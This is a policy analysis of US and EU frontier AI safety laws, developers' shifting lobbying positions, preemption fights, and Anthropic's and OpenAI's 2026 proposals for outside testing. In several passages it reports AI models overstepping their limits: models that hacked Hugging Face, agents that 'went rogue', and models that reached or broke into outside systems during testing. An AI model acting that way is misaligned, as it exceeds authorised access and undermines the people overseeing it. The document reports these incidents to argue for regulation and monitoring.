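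The following April, OpenAI was backing SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the liability shield. Its spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis also reported that OpenAI said it had worked with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties for violating them. This seems inconsistent with the August letter, which had asked California to let developers satisfy its requirements through commitments made elsewhere. One possible explanation is that OpenAI took part in private talks over the final text. A witness for one of SB 53's sponsors said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's office and "stakeholders", but did not name any companies.

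In May, WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that Lehane had since called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said that the company had never supported the shield. If so, OpenAI supported only the rest of the bill, which contained little for a frontier developer to support. According to Munis, SB 3444 also required companies to have a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing that requirement.

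OpenAI had also endorsed Illinois's SB 315 by the time the state House passed it on 27 May. This was the company's clearest departure from its position the previous summer. SB 315 required outside audits, and developers could not satisfy it by signing the EU code of practice or a federal testing agreement. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had told WIRED the week before that the company's AI policy now centred on passing a series of similar state laws.

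He set out the strategy in July. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called it "reverse federalism": states would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. He wanted the laws to have three main elements:

- a documented safety framework, with published risk assessments and results;
- reports of serious safety incidents;
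- independent audits.

Lehane also wanted to limit what states did beyond this. He warned against "policy creep" and said states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts could do better. OpenAI therefore still preferred uniform rules after changing its position. In 2025 it wanted California to accept rules made elsewhere, and in 2026 it wanted other states to copy California and add audits. The 2026 proposal would impose many more duties on OpenAI and give state officials incident reports they might never have seen under the 2025 one.

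In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The headline of The Next Web's article, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, is slightly misleading. According to the article itself, OpenAI fought SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, described the company's claim to have supported SB 53 as "a little funny".

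OpenAI repeated the claim on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. OpenAI did support Illinois's SB 315 while the legislature was considering it. Its documented support for New York's RAISE Act dates from the signing. It supported California's SB 53 only after the bill became law, though a reader who didn't know about the August letter would probably assume it had done so earlier.

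In the same post, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including two on independent assessors and auditors. Lehane wrote that the company had not endorsed some of them in the past but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. All four bills had already passed the legislature without OpenAI's help and were awaiting Newsom's decision. The endorsements could still influence whether he signed them, which made them more useful than support announced after a signing.

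### The companies that said little

Representatives of four business groups, including the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, spoke against SB 53 at a committee hearing in September 2025, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, then asked Senator Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position. He replied that he could not speak for them.

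The Chamber of Progress, which listed Google and Amazon as partners according to a May 2026 WIRED report, opposed SB 53. On the day of the Illinois House vote, the group wrote to legislators asking them to reject SB 315. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, names NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as other opponents of the Illinois bill. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the bill, according to an NBC News report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

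The trade groups' letters don't prove that Google or Amazon wanted the bills to fail, since a group may speak for its most worried members and a company can disagree with the letters without leaving. But a company that wanted SB 53 to pass could easily have said so, as Anthropic did. Google and Amazon did not, so they shouldn't be counted as supporters, though their silence isn't enough evidence to count them as opponents.

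Before Newsom signed California's SB 53, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the bill was a step towards the balanced regulation Meta wanted, though it could be improved (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). The company used almost the same words after the signing, calling the law "a positive step". *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) cited *Politico*'s judgement that neither Meta nor OpenAI had openly championed SB 53.

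In August 2025 Meta had also launched Meta California, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the fund's purpose as discouraging AI regulation. That is a journalist's description, and the fund's existence does not establish Meta's view of SB 53, but it is a reason for caution about reading a polite statement as a wish for more laws like SB 53.

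### Who signed the EU Code

The EU Code received much broader backing than any of the state laws. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as full signatories. OpenAI committed to the Code in July 2025, before Google and Anthropic had stated their positions. It saw the Code as a workable way to meet European rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that month that his company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's repost of his comments. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported that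 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed by early August.

These companies had a practical reason to sign. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it promises companies that prove their compliance another way. A developer that disliked every duty in the AI Act might still sign, because it would have the same duties if it refused.

A company could sign the Code before it was doing everything in it. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office accepts that signatories may need time to fully implement some measures, such as those on cybersecurity. Signing is still more definite than a statement to a newspaper, because the signatory has told its regulator which specific measures it intends to follow. These include handing over documents that no American state requires.

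xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Its statement acknowledged that this part of the Code promotes AI safety but called other parts "profoundly detrimental" to innovation, and it considered the copyright provisions too broad, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Safety*. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) dates the announcement to 31 July. The company must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. For catastrophic risk, though, xAI accepted the same chapter as the full signatories.

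Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. A company could make the second objection and still accept the act itself, so the refusal is better evidence of Meta's view of the Code's extra measures than of its view of disclosure in general.

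Meta and xAI also show that a company's position on one law poorly predicts its position on another. Meta rejected the Code, then spoke well of SB 53 two months later. xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter, which is more demanding than SB 53 in several respects, but took no clear public position on the American laws.

### A federal standard

Nearly every company that discussed the state laws said it would prefer a federal one. A federal law could be stricter or weaker than SB 53, and could add to state laws or displace them, so the details of each company's proposal matter more than the shared preference. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the published positions of five developers and found large differences.

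Anthropic proposed disclosure rules in July 2025, but by the time of the comparison it wanted much more, including a federal agency that could test models and block their release. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic opposed displacing state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. They also describe its approach to transparency as the most extensive of the five.

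OpenAI moved from a general preference for federal rules to a request for mandatory ones. Its September 2026 post asked Congress for common requirements for testing and independent assessment, and for clear rules on reporting incidents. In July, Lehane had called many provisions of a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "worthy of support", and in September he wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar. These statements commit the company to supporting some federal law, but it could still object to almost any specific bill.

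Google, which made no comparable statement on SB 53, proposed a federal system. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would submit its own certification to an industry-funded body supervised by the government. Established audit firms would check companies every year, at first mainly on whether they had followed their own processes. Illinois already requires something close to this, and Google could have endorsed it there.

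Microsoft's main proposal dates from 2023, before any of the state bills. It included annual transparency reports, government licences for deploying powerful models and advance notice of large training runs. Licensing would restrict developers far more than SB 53 does. It is unclear how much of this Microsoft still wants, even though its trade association later opposed SB 53.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that developers give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff while training was still under way. Officials might learn more from examining such a model than from reading its system card, and they would learn it sooner. But Pielemeier and colleagues found that Zuckerberg did not mention external audits in his proposal and said little about transparency reports, so the public might learn nothing. He also rejected review before release, arguing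 that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead.

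## Objections to state disclosure laws and to the developers' motives

Supporters and opponents of the state laws mostly agree that a good federal law would be better. Anthropic said so in its letter backing SB 53, but added that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The two sides disagree about what states should do in the meantime, and many trade groups and federal officials think states should leave frontier AI alone. Other critics suspect that developers back rules that cost them little or that burden their competitors. The two objections need separate answers, since a state might be the right body to pass a law even if a company supports it for selfish reasons.

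### The case against state rules

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a rule that California imposes on its training or testing affects customers in Ohio, who had no vote on it. If many states passed such rules, with different definitions, deadlines and audit standards, a developer would have to repeat similar work many times. Two states' requirements might even conflict. States also lack the classified intelligence needed to assess some national security risks. And any time American developers lose to paperwork could help their Chinese competitors.

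Federal officials have made several of these points. In November 2025 President Trump demanded one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). It would still have let states enforce their general child-protection laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a milder case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They credited the states with serious work but argued that AI risks cross state lines.

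SB 53's registered opponents included the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed arguments only from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In the printed passages, the three groups attacked the bill's details more than California's right to legislate:

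- Summaries of internal-use risk every three months were unnecessarily frequent, and criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from Cal OES.
- A $1 million fine could punish a paperwork error, so companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.
- California's general whistleblower law was already robust, and the bill's standard of "specific and substantial danger" was subjective.
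- A developer should not answer for a model that an unaffiliated company had substantially modified.
- The bill should not spare small developers, since companies such as China's DeepSeek could build models as risky as those of large ones.

The worry about theft is reasonable, because a collection of companies' private risk assessments would attract thieves. The act restricts access to the summaries, but that protects them only if Cal OES has good security. The last complaint overstated the exemption, since smaller frontier developers still have some duties, including incident reporting.

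### How much the laws conflict

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave an example of conflicting duties at a panel discussion (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect or keep to do it. A company could struggle to obey both requirements.

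The frontier laws' deadlines do not conflict, because a developer that reports an incident in time for New York has also met California's longer limit. Since the three statutes share many definitions, a large developer complying with all of them mostly faces additional filings, fees and, in Illinois, an audit.

CCIA has put a much larger figure on the cost of state AI laws, estimating in November 2025 that preempting them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and the whole estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025, few of which concerned frontier developers, so it is very weak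 evidence of the cost of a disclosure law that covers a small number of companies.

The argument about competing with China has a similar weakness. OpenAI strengthened its own security for training and evaluation after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said in August 2026 that this had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 sets no security standard that would have required the work.

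Utah offers a rough test of whether the administration objects to inconsistent rules or to state rules in general. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill with SB 53's computing threshold, $500 million revenue test and 15-day reporting deadline. The main additions were child protection plans for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Utah could have removed the additions if they had been the only problem, so the administration's objection probably went beyond inconsistency.

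States are poorly placed to manage national security risks, as Lehane had told Newsom, but for much of this period the federal government was not offering to manage them instead. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and had responded mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. He dates the change in its approach to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Before then, a state that deferred to Washington would have been relying on voluntary agreements.

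### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from Congress

OpenAI accepts much of the objection but would still let states act. Under its proposal, "reverse federalism", states pass matching laws that Congress later adopts. If the laws really matched, complying with ten would cost little more than complying with one. Lehane argued that Congress would find it easier to create a single system if it built on the laws of large states. He also wanted states to keep experimenting in other areas, such as youth protection and energy.

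States that match each other's laws would also copy each other's mistakes. If California's list of reportable incidents is too narrow, every state that matches it will miss the same failures. Strict matching would also have prevented Illinois from adding audits. That addition improved OpenAI's preferred standard, and Lehane now counts audits among the essential parts of a state law.

Anthropic leaves the states more room with its condition that a federal law must be at least as strong as the company's June 2026 proposal before it displaces state law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company also wanted preemption to be "surgical", so that states could still regulate child safety, consumer protection and other matters outside the federal law. The condition would stop Congress from passing a weak law mainly to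 get rid of stronger state ones. It is less helpful for judging a federal law that is stronger than Anthropic's proposal in some ways and weaker in others.

### Where preemption stands

As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Amodei had opposed. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

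Alan Butler, who leads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued since the executive order appeared that it can direct federal lawyers and grants but can't repeal a state statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC also disputes a July 2026 Federal Trade Commission proposal that would have federal regulation override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Colorado replaced that act with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

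In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026 that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the preemption, and Fiefia later told the panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock thought that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

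The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Her office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at, which suggests that existing laws would not survive despite the word "new".

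Government could learn more under this bill than under the state laws it would displace. SB 53 requires developers to report theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. Trahan's summary of the bill includes no such condition for theft or loss of control. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that preemption would take effect at once, while the federal market for outside checks on companies would take years to set up. Until then, government might have less oversight than it gave up. ARI also noted that the preemption clause had no expiry date.

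Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a different version of the bill. Her "floor preemption" would displace weaker state laws but let more protective ones stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might advance the bill without him. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

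A federal floor would come closer to Anthropic's condition and give the trade associations less of the uniformity they want. It could also be hard to apply. For example, a state law might have a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but a narrower list of incidents, and someone would have to decide whether that made it more protective. President Trump could also veto a bill that set such a floor. At the panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect it to.

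### How legislators narrowed SB 53

Suspicion about the developers' motives starts with what California's legislators removed from SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the text of 5 September 2025 with the version it had earlier approved by 10 votes to 0, and said the bill had become narrower to address "opposition concerns". The table lists the main changes and their effects on disclosure.

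| Provision | Earlier version | Text of 5 September 2025 | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None | No outside check on companies' documents, though the first was more than four years away |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million | Developers between the two figures need not publish a framework |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Weaker reason to comply |
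| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Weight theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury | Many near misses go unreported |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | The state gets summaries, but the public gets nothing |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors | Outside testers and auditors lose protection |
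| Updating which developers the law covers | Attorney General could do so by regulation | Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature | Slower to cover new developers |

The new, narrower definition of an incident affected what California could learn in 2026 more than the loss of audits did. The definition applied from the law's first day, while the audits would not have started until 2030.

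The Business Software Alliance objected to mandatory audits on 21 August, and by 5 September the bill no longer required them. Anthropic endorsed the narrower bill on 8 September, while OpenAI welcomed it only after Newsom had signed it.

The dates do not show that either company caused the changes, and the committee did not say who had asked for each amendment. Anthropic's template for disclosure rules contained no audits, which is consistent with the company having influenced their removal. But it had suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, the figure that legislators abandoned. The Business Software Alliance is more likely to have influenced the removal of audits, because it asked for that change shortly beforehand. Newsom may also have influenced it, since his office took part in the final negotiations and he had vetoed a bill with audits the year before.

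The trade groups also didn't get everything they wanted. The joint letter objected to exempting developers based on their size, but the amendments raised the revenue threshold fivefold. After the bill reached its final form, the three groups were still asking for time to correct violations and for narrower whistleblower rules.

### The charge that regulation protects incumbents

Regulation that applies to every company can still help large ones, because a compliance team takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. According to an essay in Lawfare, early rules for AI may entrench the companies best able to comply, which would then have less reason to pursue disruptive technology.

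In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security while models were still in training or evaluation. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, said the extra costs would fall on "smaller upstarts" and could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that the protections might be needed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), who reports his comments in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had used the same reasoning against state rules in its letter to Newsom a year earlier.

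The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* accuses AI companies more broadly of welcoming regulation only when they have designed it. Its best example is the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, external auditors and a board committee on AI, but according to the column, the text does not mention government oversight. The AI critic Gary Marcus summarised the companies' message as "We agree not to be regulated".

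The column compares this with Sam Bankman-Fried's support, before his exchange collapsed, for giving a small, overstretched agency control of cryptocurrency. It warns that CAISI, OpenAI's preferred federal body, could become a tool of the industry. It also quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that companies present AI as if no laws covered it, when existing laws, such as product liability, already apply to them.

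The accusation applies more to the accord than to the state laws, because the accord is voluntary, while SB 53 allows the Attorney General to sue a large developer that breaks its published framework. Khan's point is a useful warning against treating disclosure as a substitute for liability. But product liability mostly works after someone has been harmed, and it doesn't give officials regular reports about risks inside a company.

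### What the rules cost their backers

A company with a selfish motive can still be right about a law. Its motive is a reason to check its claims more carefully, for example by asking what the company would lose if legislators did as it asked.

SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, because the company already did most of what the law required. Anthropic wrote in its support letter that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. These facts support the charge that Anthropic backed a law that would burden it little, but they weaken the charge that it backed the law to hurt its main rivals, which were already doing most of the same things. The burden is heavier for a large developer that publishes little, and the law is meant to make such companies disclose their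 practices.

The later proposals would place heavier burdens on their backers. The Illinois law that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed will make them pay for yearly audits. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, government could block one of the company's models, and fines would rise with its global revenue. The Next Web points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and has used its support for regulation to stand out from competitors. The proposal may well improve Anthropic's reputation, but it would also put the release of its most valuable product at risk.

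The motive behind OpenAI's August request is harder to infer. OpenAI had just paid for stronger security, so a law that made rivals do the same would remove their cost advantage. But a company that sincerely thought the safeguards necessary would want the same law, because otherwise competitors could undercut it by skipping them. OpenAI's motive therefore cannot settle whether the law is justified, and legislators would do better to ask whether monitoring during training catches dangerous failures and which developers can afford it.

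SB 53's exemptions address much of the complaint about small companies. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model, or trains a model using less than 10^26 FLOP, has no duties under the act. A smaller frontier developer avoids the most expensive duties and the civil penalties, and reporting incidents is a modest burden for a company that can afford a training run above that threshold.

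The exemptions could cover fewer companies over time, because cheaper computing will let smaller companies train models above a fixed threshold. The committee's analysis describes the opposite danger, that more efficient training will let developers build models that fall below the threshold but can cause catastrophic harm. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting in January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

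Exempting new companies also conflicts with the trade groups' demand that the law cover every developer whose models could be dangerous. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a new company can raise billions from investors before it sells much. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it counts a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A company that had spent $2 billion and had $200 million in revenue would have to publish a framework under that bill, but not under SB 53.

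## Why Anthropic and OpenAI said disclosure was no longer enough

In June 2026 both developers that had backed the state laws asked Congress to go further. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, and the same month Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The companies agreed that outsiders should test the most capable models, but disagreed about what should happen after a bad result. Amodei's main reason for going further was that a danger had already arrived, while OpenAI's was that governments still lacked information.

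### Amodei's argument

Amodei still thought that Anthropic had been right to ask only for disclosure in 2025. He argued that the reason for stopping there had since lapsed:

1. While the risks were unclear, governments did better to require disclosure than to write detailed safety rules.
2. Once a risk took a definite shape, legislators could write precise rules for it.
3. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, showed that frontier models already pose serious risks to cybersecurity.
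4. Biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from models that act on their own may not be far behind.
5. Frontier models should therefore have to pass technical tests and audits, as aircraft do, and government should be able to block or reverse a release that falls short.

The evidence for the third step is fairly good. According to Anthropic's *Policy*, a page that sets out the company's positions, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in leading operating systems, web browsers and open-source software. Anthropic built the model and supplied the figure, but software maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real, which makes the claim easier to verify than most claims about AI risk.

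Amodei wants outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. By his own account, though, only cyber risk had clearly arrived. If rules should wait until a risk is definite, his essay supports a law on cyber testing and perhaps little else.

He needs a different premise to support the other three, which is that waiting for clear evidence would do too much harm. He says something like this about biology, where he thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and an attack could be far more severe. That may be a good reason to act before the evidence is in, but it conflicts with the case for requiring disclosure first, which was that legislators should wait for that evidence before going further.

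Anthropic's proposal leaves the choice of tests open, which eases some of the old worry about rigid rules because the statute couldn't easily lock in the wrong test. Developers would explain how they evaluate each risk, and an outside evaluator would judge whether the explanation was good enough. However, legislators could have written the same statute in 2025, so this part of the case depends little on Mythos Preview.

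The comparison with aircraft is also loose. An aviation regulator can check a design against engineering standards refined over decades, whereas Anthropic concedes that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline. Amodei also compares AI to drugs, but later in the same essay he complains that drug regulators typically spend seven to eight years on a candidate and need to move faster. He says slow regulation worries him more for the products of AI-driven science than for AI itself. An opponent could reasonably ask why an AI regulator would not become just as slow.

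### Three complaints about disclosure

In June 2026, Anthropic and Amodei said that disclosure was not enough because a developer's own assessment is unreliable, officials who know of a danger cannot stop it, and legislatures move too slowly. These complaints need different evidence and lead to different laws.

The objection to self-assessment is that developers may overlook or play down risks, which makes their information less reliable, so someone else should examine the same models. This argument applied equally in 2025. California's working group favoured third-party assessment in June of that year, a month before Anthropic published a template for disclosure rules that included no outside check. A wrong assessment can do more harm when the model is more dangerous, but Mythos Preview is an odd example because its developer published alarming facts about it. Amodei gave no case in which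 outsiders found a serious danger that the developer had missed, which would have been much better evidence.

Better information would not fix a lack of legal power, which Americans for Responsible Innovation had identified as a weakness of SB 53 the year before. Mythos Preview is better evidence for this complaint, because everyone could know about the danger and still have no procedure for dealing with it.

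Washington still had some power to intervene. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Smith, Microsoft's president, told Nolan that the government had been right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk, but that export controls were the only regulatory tool it could use.

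The complaint that lawmaking is too slow is the most damaging to the original strategy. Amodei thinks that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to something like "a country of geniuses". He also worries that policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind.

Suppose that a required report reveals a new danger nine months before anyone can exploit it, and that a law to address the danger takes two years to pass and come into effect. The law will be fifteen months late, even though the report worked as intended. Legislators can vote quickly, as the Illinois House did when it passed SB 315 two weeks after the bill's sponsors announced it. But that law does not require developers to hire auditors until January 2028.

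If legislatures are this slow, disclosure gives enough warning only when it comes years before the danger, or when an official already has the power to act on it. Amodei's reluctance to propose stricter rules now has the same problem. He writes that the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aeroplanes and need stricter rules than he proposes, but that policymakers should not get ahead of themselves. Anthropic said much the same about testing in 2025. Amodei partly addresses the problem by saying that governments should lay the foundations now for a quicker response.

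### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) set out its detailed proposal in the Advanced AI Framework, which it wrote mainly for the US federal government. The duties would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold matches the one in the EU's AI Act, and the spending test, like that in the FRONTIER Act, would cover companies whose revenue is still modest.

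In one respect the coverage is narrower than California's, because a company below both financial thresholds would not have to report incidents.

Anthropic states plainly that transparency alone is not sufficient, yet a large part of its proposal is more transparency. Compared with SB 53, it would add several disclosures:

- At least every six months, a developer would publish a risk report on all the models it serves to customers, plus any substantially riskier models that it uses internally. California gets summaries of internal-use risk, but in confidence.
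- Readers of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning, and to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information.
- A developer would report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not require.
- It would certify every year that it had complied with its own safety framework, and would face penalties for material misrepresentation.
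- It would give the government agency detailed security documents on request, and tell it what kinds of weakness turned up when testers tried to break into its systems.

The risk reports are probably the most valuable of these. A system card describes one model at the time of its release, when the company may already be using a stronger one internally. If companies reported regularly on all their models, the public would also learn about the ones they don't sell.

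Other parts of the proposal are less demanding than existing law. The 15-day deadline for incident reports matches California's but is much longer than New York's. Developers would have to publish a system card only when they offered a model for general access. A release to a few selected customers would not require one, although the next risk report would have to cover the model. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident only if it caused death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the break-in could go unreported unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

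Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and system cards and to the most capable models, and could question the company. It would then state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's risk assessment and whether the redactions were appropriate. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check redactions, so the review would improve the company's own documents as well as add a second opinion.

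Amodei's essay appears stricter than the framework. He wrote that a qualified third party should test each model above a computing threshold. Under the framework, developers run their own tests, and the evaluator examines the models and gives a separate assessment. The framework does not require the evaluator to do this before a release. If an evaluator finished its review in March and the company launched a new model in May, customers might have the model for months before an outsider assessed it. The essay is also firmer on blocking releases. The framework offers several options for doing so, but only as something that should "ultimately" be possible.

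### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called the requirements of the three state laws a foundation for federal legislation and "not its endpoint". The company's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI said it saw early signs of this in existing systems, and that policymakers had limited visibility into how far it had gone and whether safeguards were keeping up. It thought elected governments should make decisions about the pace of AI development and would need reliable measurements to do so.

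OpenAI therefore wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it money, technical staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

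OpenAI's blueprint rules out letting CAISI halt releases. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, treats this position as a sharp difference from Anthropic's proposal. Pielemeier and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not addressed the question, but they worked from two other OpenAI documents.

The mandatory evaluation would also have an exception. If CAISI could not finish within a fixed period because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. If Congress passed the law but underfunded CAISI, developers could therefore release models before CAISI had finished testing them.

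OpenAI recognised that testing models before release would not give government enough information, because a company can use a powerful model internally for a long time. It proposed periodic assessments by CAISI-certified bodies, which would report their findings to CAISI. The assessments would cover progress towards recursive self-improvement, highly capable models in internal use, security, and the developer's monitoring of its own systems. Developers would also undergo annual audits of their compliance with the law and with their own safety frameworks.

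Most of these proposals would give government better information without giving it more control over releases. In July Lehane wrote that CAISI could help shift safety policy from relying mainly on accountability after harm occurs to preventing it. Without the power to block releases, though, CAISI could prevent harm only if developers accepted its recommendations, either willingly or under pressure from bad publicity.

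### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules in September

Lehane was more urgent in his post of 9 September, asking Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before its scheduled adjournment in December. His main reason was that AI had begun to accelerate AI research. OpenAI's agents could already perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and he wrote that the prospect of AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He added that frontier companies still largely set their own rules for managing the gravest risks.

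Taken literally, an objection to voluntary commitments supports making rules binding, but disclosure laws such as SB 53 are already binding. OpenAI makes a stronger case for going beyond such laws in the June blueprint, where it explains what governments still cannot find out.

Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the call came after some of the company's own agents "went rogue" and after several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers reached outside systems during testing. Lehane did not give those incidents as his reason for wanting national rules, but two of his requests fit them closely. He wanted the rules to require developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent. He also wanted developers to have to notify an organisation promptly in writing when a model, during development or evaluation,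 got past the organisation's security without authorisation and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

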